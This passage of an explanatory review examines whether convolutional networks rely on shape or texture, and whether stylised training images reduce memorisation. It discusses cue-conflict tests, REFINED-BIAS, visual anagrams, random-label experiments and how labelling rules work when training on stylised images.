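The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture, but nearly three quarters when the finer shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ordinary CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

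They also suggest a different reading of the 2018 results. Many of the texture pictures were filled with objects of one kind, so the "texture" of a chair contained the contours of chairs. A network that classifies a boat with chair texture as a chair may be responding to those contours. If so, some of the classifications that Geirhos and colleagues counted as texture-based were based on local shape.

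If that is right, stylisation removes texture, which ordinary networks need less than people thought, and keeps much of the local contour information, which they need most. A network could then do well on stylised images by relying more on the local contours it had already learned to detect.

The comparison between 80% and 28% isn't quite fair, though, because the two transformations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture or shape remains after each one. Their texture measure combines local variation in brightness with the amount of high-frequency content, and their shape measure combines two scores for how well edges and gradients match the original. A bilateral filter of nearly the same strength as in the experiment left 52% of the texture measure, whereas the six-by-six shuffle left only 18% of the shape measure. The network that kept 80% of its accuracy may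 therefore still have had access to about half of the texture.

Kim and colleagues similarly object that the method doesn't fully account for low-level texture. Burgert and colleagues accept that smoothing can leave traces that still look like texture. But high-frequency content includes sharp outlines, which the filter is supposed to keep, so some of the remaining 52% is probably not texture. Burgert and colleagues also tried Gaussian blur, which removes more texture but damages shape too. The pattern across data sets was similar.

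Shuffling also creates false edges wherever two squares meet. People still kept 76% of their accuracy, so the shuffled images contained enough information to identify most objects. The edges may disrupt networks more than they disrupt people. The modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's figure from 28% to 62% with the same architecture. The network may have learned to use a wider range of cues, or augmentation may have trained it to handle broken-up images. Burgert and colleagues mention the second possibility for methods that cut holes in the training pictures.

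The best cue also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial images, weakening their texture reduced accuracy substantially. Many classes in those data sets, such as fields and residential areas, are patterns with no outline of their own, so a low reliance on texture would be a defect.

### Separate images for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues still measured both cues but replaced the pictures and the score. They objected that the style transfer used to make the old pictures doesn't control how visible each cue is. In one picture, an elephant texture completely hides a keyboard, and in another, a clock texture hides the shape of a bear.

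They also checked what "shape" means in those images. For each class, they compared networks' accuracy at naming the shape in cue-conflict images with their accuracy on silhouettes, which show only global shape, and on edge drawings, which also show local contours. Networks tended to find the same classes easy in cue-conflict images and edge drawings, but there was no such match with silhouettes. The shape answers in the old test therefore seem to reflect local contours more than whole outlines.

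The new test, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images. It has ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. To make a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours as white lines on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its boundary, and rearranges them.

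Raters agreed much more about the new images than about the old ones. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa rose from 0.29 for the old images to 0.80 for the new ones on texture, and from 0.73 to 0.98 on shape. Raters named the texture correctly in 42% of the old images and 87% of the new ones.

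Part of this difference comes from the design. Raters had to identify two cues in each old image but only one in each new image, and the new images came from classes chosen because that cue was distinctive. Still, a score that treats shape and texture as equal, competing cues requires people to be able to identify the texture, and they often could not do so on the old images.

For the score, Kim and colleagues rank all of a network's classes from most to least likely and look at the position of the correct one. Sensitivity to shape is the average of one divided by this rank:

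$$\text{Shape-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{shape},i}}$$

Here N is the number of images and r is the rank of the correct shape class for image i. If the correct class ranks first, second and hundredth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Plain accuracy would be one third, because it counts the second and third images equally as failures. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. This is again a ratio, but readers can check it against the two separate numbers.

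By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, which is nearly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The test also shows that the ResNets with lower numerical precision became less sensitive to both shape and texture, so the rise in their shape-bias score on the old measure did not come from better use of shape.

Kim and colleagues then compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed in how they were trained. Three were trained on images with conflicting cues, labelled by shape, a category that includes the stylised training Geirhos and colleagues used. These three had a significantly higher shape preference than the baseline network on the new test (p = 0.018; a difference this large would be unlikely if the training had no effect). The difference was not significant on the cue-conflict images (p = 0.181).

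This apparent support for stylised training rests on partly circular reasoning. Kim and colleagues judged their test by whether it confirmed the expected effect of each training method, and they expected these three networks to show a stronger shape preference. Their result can't then be independent proof that the expectation was right. When they applied Burgert and colleagues' method to the same networks, they found no such increase. They report this as a failure of that method, but the networks may not have a stronger shape preference. Three networks are also too few to show how stylised training works in general.

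The separate sensitivities to shape and texture are more informative. Among the 32 networks, those with higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs tended to be more sensitive to both. On the old images, the more accurate networks preferred texture when the architecture was fixed, but shape when different architectures were compared. The new results are correlations, so they don't prove that using both cues causes higher accuracy, but they are consistent with the 16-point loss on photographs that Geirhos and colleagues found after training on stylised images alone.

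REFINED-BIAS does not show whether a network uses an object's overall form, because its shape images contain the object's parts as well as its outline. A network could identify a clock from the hands and numerals alone.

### Local contours in the wrong places

Researchers can separate global from local shape by keeping an object's parts and disrupting their arrangement, as Baker, Lu and colleagues did in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). This reduced people's accuracy to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. Changing the local contours instead made the networks fail, while people had no difficulty. The networks had not been trained on stylised images, so the experiment left open whether such training would make a difference.

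Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested a network trained on stylised images. They made two scrambled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs by applying the texture half of the method behind the cue-conflict images to random noise. The scrambled versions reproduce local details such as eyes and feathers, but in the wrong places.

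The task is to pick the odd one out from the photograph and its two scrambled versions. To find a network's choice, the researchers compare the lists of numbers that its final layer produces for the three images, and select the image whose list is farthest, on average, from the other two. The network therefore picks the photograph only if its lists for the two scrambled versions are closer to each other than either is to the list for the photograph. Choosing at random would succeed a third of the time.

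Thirty-two people saw each set of three images for 0.8 seconds and were right 85.5% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 was right 69.4% of the time. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained only on stylised images was right 52.6% of the time, even though it had a higher shape bias than the ordinary one.

That network may have been at a disadvantage, because the test uses photographs and the network's last round of training had used none. Wen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with 100 extra stylised images per class. It scored 73.3%, slightly better than the ordinary network, but the two networks' training recipes also differed, which could explain the gap. The extra images doubled top-1 accuracy on stylised images, from 26.1% to 52.2%. The network therefore became much better at handling changes of style, while its sensitivity to the arrangement of parts hardly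 changed.

The reverse also happened. When Wen and colleagues added scrambled images to the training data as 1,000 separate classes, the network's score on the odd-one-out test rose to 98.6%, but its accuracy on stylised images stayed at about 25%. This is good evidence that resisting a change of style and noticing a change of arrangement are separate abilities. The 98.6% should be treated with some caution because the same kind of program made the training and test images, and the network might have learned to detect the program's traces. A similar doubt applies to the vision transformer that scored 93.7%, above the human result, after learning to fill in hidden parts of images.

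Wen and colleagues also mapped the pixels where small changes most affected each network's output. In a picture of an owl, after training on stylised images, these pixels often covered little more than an eye. The researchers suggest that an eye is a reliable cue in stylised images because it looks much the same in every painting style. After training on scrambled images, the pixels covered most of the owl. The maps don't show how a network combines the parts of an image, but they agree with the test scores.

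The first network arguably uses shape, since an eye has a shape, but this is a much weaker conclusion than people usually draw from an 81% shape bias. Cats and owls both have eyes in a face, and a network that depends on one distinctive part will fail when something hides that part.

### The same pieces in two arrangements

The odd-one-out test measures whether a network can detect a change in an arrangement, not whether it can use the arrangement to name an object. Baker and Elder (2022) came closer to testing recognition in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, which used animal silhouettes with the lower half flipped. However, flipping doesn't change a symmetrical object, and black silhouettes look very different from photographs.

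Doshi, Konkle and colleagues solved this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) with pairs of images made from identical pieces. The same 16 square pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network that only adds up the evidence from each piece must therefore give the same answer to both images.

A diffusion model makes the pairs by gradually removing noise from a picture. At each step, it calculates a correction that would make the picture look more like a wolf. It then rearranges the squares and calculates a second correction that would make the new arrangement look more like an elephant. It returns the second correction to the original arrangement, combines it with the first, and applies the result. Repeating this produces a single set of squares that looks like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant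 in the other.

The test has 72 pairs of images drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it names both images correctly. Guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%. A network that always recognised the wolf and never the elephant would score zero on pairs of those two animals, so strong recognition of a few local parts does not help.

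A network might instead recognise the animal from the new contours that form where two squares meet. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, which can use only small patches. These contours are evidently not enough, because the three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, close to chance, although the best of them is right on 61% of ordinary photographs.

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Stylised training greatly increased the shape bias of the networks that Doshi and colleagues compared, but had little or no effect on their Configural Shape Score, which measures how well a network uses the arrangement of parts. Adversarial training and a method that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer had the same results.

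Other kinds of training made much larger differences. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar accuracy on ImageNet, at about 75% and 76%, but the one trained with captions scored 77.8% on the anagrams, compared with 23.6% for the one trained with class labels. Networks can learn to use global shape, so the poor result for stylised training doesn't mean the test is impossible.

Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches could exchange information inside a high-scoring transformer. When they limited each patch to those one or two steps away, the model's score on the anagrams fell sharply, especially if they did this in the middle layers. When they allowed only distant patches, the score barely changed. This supports the claim that the test measures how a network combines information from across the image.

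For their most direct criticism of the shape bias, they removed the texture from the background of the cue-conflict images and kept it inside the object's outline. The shape cue was unchanged, yet the shape bias rose substantially across the 86 networks they tested. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the one that stylised training produces on the original images. Changing the images involved no retraining, so the networks could not have become better at recognising shape; the images just contained less texture. Stylised training may raise the score for much the same reason, by reducing the influence of texture.

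The Configural Shape Score predicts robustness better than the shape bias does. Across the 86 networks, its correlation with accuracy on noisy images was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the shape bias. Its correlation with the tendency to rely on the object instead of the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32. These networks also differ in size, design and amount of training data, any of which could improve both the Configural Shape Score and robustness. Even if using global shape does help with noise, it probably doesn't explain the gains from stylised training, which hardly changes the Configural Shape Score.

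### Outlines filled with crosses

A larger comparison of people and networks appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reports that Kato, He and colleagues tested more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes, and some showed a texture such as fur with no outline. Others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

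The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026) quotes Biyu He, who led the study, as saying that no model had fully reproduced the human pattern. Networks trained on images with text were generally closer to people, but lost that advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested it on its own. These results are less favourable to caption training than the anagram results, perhaps because a black silhouette lacks the inner details that every anagram contains.

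dpa-AFX mentions networks with many designs and training methods but does not single out stylised training, so the general result is not direct evidence about Stylized-ImageNet. A follow-up experiment is still useful for judging the shape bias as a score. The researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, while most networks failed and gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail".

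The shape-bias formula would ignore nearly all of those failures, because no category counts as the texture answer for small crosses. A network that recognised 5 of 100 cross-filled outlines and called the other 95 chain mail would have 5 shape answers, no texture answers and a shape bias of 100%.

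## Whether a network can still memorise stylised images

The second half of the argument for stylisation is that varied appearance makes images harder to memorise. Experiments with random labels show how easily networks memorise ordinary photographs, and give some idea of what stylising them could change.

### Fitting random labels

In the best-known test of memorisation, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every training photograph a random label, so that a cat might be labelled "truck", and trained ordinary CNNs on them. A network can get such labels right only by memorising the label for each image.

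The researchers used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 in 1,000 classes. The networks were versions of Inception, a standard CNN design. The table shows their accuracy without augmentation or any other measure against memorising.

| Photographs and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.8% |
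| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.2% | 0.1% |

With random labels, test accuracy can be no better than guessing. Surprisingly, the researchers' networks still fit the training labels, with no change to the training settings and in only a few times the usual training time. The networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

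Another experiment randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the whole training set, and their test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. A network can therefore learn general cues from some images while memorising others, so one that is accurate on new images may still have memorised some of its training images.

### Why capacity alone cannot force generalisation

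The two CIFAR-10 networks in the table have the same design, number of adjustable weights (1.6 million) and training accuracy, but only one can recognise new photographs. Both had room to memorise, so the difference must come from the labels and from how training responds to them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle, observing that such networks generalise well even though the range of rules open to them is not simple.

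Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with only two layers and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different images of d numbers each. The proof reduces each image to a weighted sum of its pixels, with the weights chosen so that no two images get the same sum. It then sets a threshold just below each sum and assigns each threshold a unit whose output is zero below the threshold and rises in a straight line above it.

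Suppose three images get the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. Only the first unit responds to the first image, with an output of 0.5, so a weight of 2 gives the correct label. On the second image, the first unit contributes 3 and the second unit outputs 0.5, so the second weight must be −6. The same reasoning gives 10 for the third weight. Each new weight sets the output for one image without changing the outputs for earlier ones, so the method works for any number of images and any labels.

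This construction works whatever the images show, whether paintings, photographs or noise. For Stylized-ImageNet (SIN), at 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, it needs about 2.7 million weights, and ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million. The theorem only proves that suitable weights exist for one special network, but the random-label experiments show that ordinary training can find such weights in ordinary networks.

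A large enough network can therefore memorise any fixed set of distinct images, so lack of capacity cannot force it to generalise. Repainting every photograph once does not change this, because the number of images stays the same. If a network trained on SIN learns a general cue, it does so because training favours that cue over memorising. Simplicity bias is one reason training might favour it.

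### What augmentation changes

Augmentation reduces the gap between training and test accuracy, which is the usual sign of memorising. On ImageNet with true labels, Zhang and colleagues found that augmentation alone raised test accuracy from 59.8% to 73.0% and lowered training accuracy from 99.5% to 92.3%. The gap fell from 40 points to 19.

Altering the images did not stop their networks from memorising, though. In an appendix, the researchers trained the small Inception network on random labels again, but altered each CIFAR-10 photograph afresh on every pass. The network fitted 99.93% of the labels with random cropping, and 99.28% with random mirroring and rotation by up to 25 degrees. The researchers had to train it for longer, so the variation did make memorising harder, as the argument for stylisation requires.

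Mirroring and rotation are mild changes compared with a new painting style. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) tested a stronger mixture by combining random crops, colour changes, greyscale and mirroring with mixup, which blends two images and their labels. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, still fitted all the random labels on CIFAR-10. But it made no visible progress for about 3,000 passes through the data, and what it eventually learned was different.

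The researchers took the features that the network computes before its last few layers. They classified each new photograph using the true labels of the 20 training photographs with the most similar features. Accuracy was 40.6% with an untrained network and 12.4% after training on random labels without augmentation. It was 76.2% after training on random labels with augmentation, even though no true labels were used to train the network. In that network, only the last layers had memorised the random labels, while the earlier ones had learned features useful for recognising objects.

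Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the number of copies. They made a fixed set of altered copies of each photograph and gave every copy its own random label. More copies made the labels harder to fit, until the network could no longer fit them in about a million training steps. When all the copies of a photograph shared one random label, adding copies made the network's features more useful, up to a plateau. Apparently the network could not store so many copies separately, so it learned what copies of the same photograph have in common.

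This is the best evidence for the part of the argument about memorising, but it gives little support to the argument as applied to SIN, because SIN has only one repainted copy of each photograph. Even with many copies, shape is not the only thing they share, since repainting also preserves position, size and background layout.

### Surface cues that carry over to new photographs

Making images harder to memorise does not stop a network from using a shortcut, because a shortcut also works on new images from the same collection. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) asked how networks could do so well on new photographs if they had not learned what the objects look like. They answered that training and test photographs share the same surface statistics.

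They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10. For one, they removed the high frequencies, keeping a little over a third of all frequencies. For the other, they gave each frequency a 10% chance of being deleted, and deleted the same ones from every image. They judged by eye that the objects were still easy to recognise, but did not test this with other people. The table gives the error rates of a 200-layer network on new images.

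| Trained on | Unaltered photographs | High frequencies removed | Random frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| High frequencies removed | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random frequencies removed | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

Each network had a low error rate on new images of the kind it had trained on, so it had not just memorised its training set. Error rates rose by as much as 28 points when the frequencies changed. A 92-layer network gave similar results. Both networks also showed this pattern on photographs of house numbers, though their error rates rose less.

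Jo and Bengio conclude that CNNs tend to learn surface regularities instead of higher-level concepts. The errors show that a network can generalise within a data set while depending on something a person would hardly notice. On their own, they don't prove the broader conclusion, because a network might use shape and still be confused by the ripples that filtering adds to an image.

The network in the last row had the training closest to stylisation, because it saw each photograph with several kinds of surface. Its error rates differ by less than two points across the three test sets. Jo and Bengio still doubt that it learned concepts, and think it more likely became robust only to the variations it had seen. They did not test it on a fourth kind of filtering, which would have helped to settle the question. The same doubt applies to a network that performs well on many painting styles.

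### True and shuffled labels on low-pass images

Researchers can also use frequency to compare a network that has memorised its data with one that has learned general cues. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with true labels and another with shuffled labels. The second needed 300 passes through the data to reach a training accuracy that the first reached in 100.

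During training, the researchers tested both networks on low-pass versions of the training photographs, which lack the high frequencies. The strongest filter kept about 5% of the frequencies, leaving a very blurred picture. After one pass through the training data, the network trained on true labels classified around 40% of these blurred pictures correctly. The network trained on shuffled labels never gave more than a few of them the shuffled labels it had been trained on.

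Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels. True labels come from people, who mostly see the low frequencies, so a network that learns those first reduces its error fastest. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to every frequency, so starting with the low ones no longer helps. Another possibility is that memorised answers are fragile and any large change to an image would have disturbed them. The researchers did not report the matching test with the low frequencies removed, which could have distinguished between the two explanations.

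They also trained networks with true labels on only part of the frequency range, then tested them on ordinary photographs. The network trained on the heavily blurred pictures reached 96.7% accuracy in training and 61.7% in testing. A second network, trained only on the higher frequencies beyond a somewhat wider cut-off, reached 97.7% in training but 9.2% in testing, no better than guessing. This second network may have memorised its images even though their labels were true. But the test photographs were unfiltered, so it may also have learned genuine high-frequency cues that stop working once the low frequencies return.

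Some high-frequency content identifies a single image, but some can also help predict the class of new images, so Wang and colleagues warn against treating its use as overfitting. They give examples of test photographs that ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high frequencies alone and wrongly from the low ones.

Wang and colleagues found that mixup made their network use much more high-frequency content. On a different measure, described below, mixup reduces memorising. These results come from different experiments, but they suggest that a form of augmentation can discourage memorising while encouraging a network to use details that people can't see. Stylisation could do the same, since it may add fine detail to every image.

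### A hundred billion pairings

The intuition that stylised images are hard to memorise owes a lot to the number of possible images. With 1,281,167 photographs and 79,434 paintings, there are

$$1{,}281{,}167 \times 79{,}434 \approx 101.8 \text{ billion}$$

ways to combine one of each. No network in this literature could store a separate answer for every one. But Geirhos and colleagues stylised each photograph "once and only once", so SIN contains just one in 79,434 of the possible pairings. Their ResNet-50 made 60 passes through the same 1.28 million pictures. In number, this is the task on which Inception fitted 95.2% of random labels.

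A fixed set of pairings even gives the network a new way to memorise. Each painting appears on about 16 photographs, nearly all from different classes. Suppose a network learned to recognise every painting and remembered the class of one photograph paired with each. It would correctly classify at least 79,434 of the 1,281,167 training images, or 6%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. To do better, it would only have to tell apart the 16 or so photographs that share a painting. Choosing paintings at random removes the link between style and class only on average, so accidental links remain in any one finished data set.

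None of these links would help with new images, which limits how much of the SIN result memorising can explain. The network reached 79.0% top-5 accuracy on stylised validation images, which it had not trained on, so it must have learned something that carries over to them. It could also have memorised many training images, but Geirhos and colleagues report accuracy only on validation images, so readers can't calculate the gap between training and validation accuracy.

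The network may also have memorised some of the original photographs, because it started with weights trained on them. *Déjà Vu* (2018) presents a test that uses a network's intermediate layers to detect which images it was trained on, even after it has been fine-tuned for another task. Such a test could show how much of that memory remains after training on stylised images.

### Drawing a new style each time

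If a program instead chose a new painting for each photograph on every pass, 60 passes would produce about 77 million pictures, nearly all different, though still less than 0.1% of the possible pairings. The network could no longer rely on seeing the same brushstrokes on the same photograph. Each painting would also now appear on nearly 1,000 photographs, so recognising it would give the network almost no information about the class.

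Jackson and colleagues went further by not taking each style from an individual painting. Their program represents a style as 100 numbers and draws a new set at random for each image, from a distribution fitted to the same collection of paintings. The styles vary continuously, so exact repeats are extremely unlikely. Restyling took about 2 milliseconds per image and added 6% to the training time, so computing time is no longer a good reason to use fixed copies.

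A photograph repainted in new styles keeps some details that identify it. The arrangement of branches behind a bird, for example, stays the same in every version, so a network could use it to memorise the label. The random-label experiments with cropping and rotation make this plausible, since the network also saw a different version of each image on each pass. Memorising individual images by their contours would count as using shape on the training set, but it would not help the network recognise other birds.

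The best setting that Jackson and colleagues found left at least half of the images unaltered. These originals recur throughout training, and the network can memorise them as it ordinarily would. Their experiment used only 5,000 labelled photographs in ten classes, few enough for memorising to be a serious concern. Style augmentation improved test accuracy in this experiment, most of all when combined with cropping, colour changes and other traditional methods.

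Jackson and colleagues describe the benefit as less overfitting, but they count dependence on the look of one collection of images as a form of overfitting. Much of their evidence comes from tests on a different collection, for example training on webcam pictures and testing on product photographs. A network could improve on such tests by relying less on shortcuts while memorising as much as before. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Through Random Style Replacement*, likewise say that restyling random patches makes training less prone to overfitting. They report better performance and faster convergence than earlier methods, but neither measures memorising.

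### Ways to measure memorising

No published study appears to have measured memorisation in a network trained on stylised images, so the claim that stylisation discourages it is inferred from other kinds of augmentation. Suitable measures exist, and results from ordinary photographs give some idea of what to expect.

The most direct one asks whether a network needs to have seen an image to classify it correctly. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate a score for each training image:

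$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training}) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out})$$

The probabilities are over repeated training runs. If networks classify an odd-looking cat correctly in 90% of runs that include it and 20% of runs that do not, the cat's score is 0.7. A cat that every network recognises either way scores 0. The drawback is that the original method requires thousands of trained networks, as *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) notes.

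The score includes memorising that helps with new images as well as fitting details that do not carry over. Feldman and Zhang found that some images with high scores substantially improve accuracy on similar test images. If only one training photograph shows a rare kind of boat, for example, remembering it may be the best way to recognise another of that kind. Stylisation might weaken both useful and useless memorising, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

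A method that needs less computation can track memorising during normal training. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each ImageNet photograph a random number from 1 to 100,000 in addition to its true label. They trained a vision transformer on the true labels, and trained one extra layer alongside it to predict the random numbers from the network's final features. Training the extra layer did not affect the network.

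By the end, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the numbers correctly. It predicted almost none correctly from the features of an untrained network, so ordinary training on true labels had made individual photographs identifiable. The only augmentation was mirroring. In a further test, mixup lowered the accuracy, but not to zero. The measure is limited because features can identify an image even if the network's answer doesn't depend on them.

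Becker and colleagues then penalised the network for making the random numbers predictable. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. The same penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer photographs per class, and didn't help when they used only a small part of ImageNet. They suggest that with few examples, the features a class appears to share may be accidents of the sample, so a network does better by memorising individual examples. If they are right, even a method that does prevent memorising would not always improve generalisation, although the argument for stylisation assumes it would.

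In another approach, membership inference, an attacker tries to work out from a network's behaviour whether a given image was in its training set. If the attacker succeeds, the network has kept some trace of the image. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) reports that networks trained with augmentation reveal less about their training images than networks trained without it, even when the attacker also uses altered copies of the images.

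Other studies contradict this. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) describes networks trained with shifted copies of CIFAR-10 photographs. They generalised better, but an attack that queried them with shifted copies became more successful. Such a network has learned to answer consistently across all the versions of a training image, and an attacker can use this consistency to identify the image as training data. In *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also found that attacks designed for networks trained with augmentation could succeed more often on them than existing attacks did on networks trained without it. A test of stylised training would therefore have to query the network with several repainted versions of each photograph, because querying it with only the original might miss most of what it had memorised.

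Stylisation could also make some images more likely to be memorised. If the repainting hides a small or faint object, the picture no longer shows what its label names, and a network can fit the label only by memorising it, as it would a random label. *Captured by Captions* (2025) reports a similar effect in CLIP. Augmenting both images and captions reduced memorisation the most. But when the researchers replaced each photograph with five images, each generated from a different caption, and trained with only one of those captions, many images no longer matched their text, memorisation increased and accuracy fell.

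## The same stylised images under different labels

In Stylized-ImageNet, each picture has only one sensible label, because the painting that supplies the style belongs to no class. If the style comes from another training photograph, the picture has two possible labels. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained networks on this second kind of image under three different labelling rules.

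### One picture, three labels

Their program picks two training photographs at random, say a chimpanzee and a lemon, and uses AdaIN to give the chimpanzee the surface of the lemon. It makes new combinations throughout training. Under the shape rule, the label is "chimpanzee", and under the texture rule it is "lemon". The remaining rule divides the label between the two:

$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_s + (1-\gamma)\, y_t$$

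Here y_s is the label of the photograph that supplied the shape, and y_t is the label of the one that supplied the texture. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.8, so the label is 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon.

A divided label makes both cues useful. The training penalty is the average of −ln p over the two classes, weighted by their shares of the label, where p is the probability that the network gives to each class. A network that recognises both the chimpanzee's shape and the lemon's texture can answer 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon, for a penalty of 0.50. If it recognises only the shape, its lowest possible penalty is 1.88, which it gets by giving chimpanzee 80% and spreading the rest evenly over the other 999 classes. If it recognises only the texture, its lowest possible penalty is 6.03.

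When the label depends entirely on shape or entirely on texture, only that cue is useful on the stylised images. In the earlier toy example, with half of the images stylised and labelled by shape, texture predicted the label correctly 72.5% of the time and shape 90%. If the stylised images were labelled by texture instead, texture would still be correct 95% of the time, while shape would fall to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. The best classifier would then follow texture when the cues conflict, even though the images are the same under both rules.

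### Results under each rule

Li and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of ordinary photographs and stylised images. Each network had two sets of normalisation layers, one for the photographs and one for the stylised images, but used the same filters for both. A normalisation layer brings the values in a network to a standard range, then multiplies each channel by one learned number and adds another. All tests used the normalisation layers for photographs.

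In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested the three resulting ResNet-50 networks alongside an ordinary one. Every column of the table except the last gives top-1 accuracy. The corrupted photographs cover 19 kinds of damage, and the stylised test images come from 16 broad categories.

| Labels on the stylised training images | Photographs | Corrupted photographs | Stylised images | Shape bias |
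|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stylised images | 76.2% | 41.1% | 37.1% | 21% |
| Shape source | 76.2% | 47.6% | 64.5% | 28% |
| Texture source | 75.3% | 41.8% | 35.5% | 20% |
| Both | 76.9% | 48.3% | 56.0% | 26% |

The texture-labelled network trained on the same variety of surfaces as the shape-labelled one, yet its shape bias and its accuracy on corrupted photographs stayed close to those of the ordinary network. Varied appearance therefore makes a network favour shape only when the labels follow the shape.

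The texture labels did have an effect. When Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network to recognise materials such as wood and glass, the texture-labelled network scored 79.2%, the one trained with divided labels 75.8%, the ordinary one 74.6% and the shape-labelled one 73.3%.

Accuracy on corrupted images rose only when the labels rewarded shape, but either a greater use of shape or a greater tolerance of surface changes could explain the gain. The shape rule also rewards a network for giving the same answer when the surface changes, whereas the texture rule rewards it for changing its answer. Accuracy on images deliberately altered to fool the network followed the same pattern: 18.4% for the ordinary network, 25.2% with shape labels, 16.8% with texture labels and 26.0% with both.

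Li and colleagues call their networks "shape-biased", "texture-biased" and "debiased", but these names are relative. Even the shape-labelled network chose the texture in 72% of the cue-conflict images that it assigned to either cue. One likely reason is its training on photographs, where texture still predicts the class. Its separate normalisation layers also let it treat photographs and stylised images differently, and the tests used the layers for photographs. Li and colleagues also applied AdaIN at half strength (α = 0.5), which may have left traces of chimpanzee fur that still matched the shape label.

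Divided labels gave the best accuracy on photographs. Li and colleagues also tested longer training, a control that Geirhos and colleagues' study lacked. Doubling the ordinary training time left ResNet-50 at 76.4%, while divided labels raised it to 76.9%. The larger ResNet-152 reached 78.6% after ordinary training, 79.1% after twice as much and 79.8% with divided labels. The gains are small, but longer training doesn't account for them. Li and colleagues think that many classes need both shape and texture cues. An obelisk has a distinctive shape and brain coral a distinctive texture, while lemons and oranges are hard to tell apart without texture.

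Changing the targets can raise the shape bias even without stylised images. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs, but combined the usual labels with the outputs of a second network. The second network was trained on data from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so mostly captures edges. Its outputs give a probability for every class, so they can indicate which classes a network that works from edges treats as similar.

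The network trained this way classified cue-conflict images by shape much more often. Removing colour lowered its accuracy by 5 points, compared with 11.5 for the ordinary network. But it was less accurate on normal photographs, at 69.7% compared with 73.9%. Kihara and colleagues describe the result as a shift in preference, not as proof that the network depends less on texture.

### Learning a feature or weighting it

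A network's shape bias can rise because training creates new shape features or gives existing ones more weight. Suppose a network's shape features give "cat" 3 points and its texture features give "elephant" 4 points, so the network answers "elephant". If training doubles the weight of the shape features, "cat" gets 6 points and the answer changes to "cat", even though the network has learned no new features.

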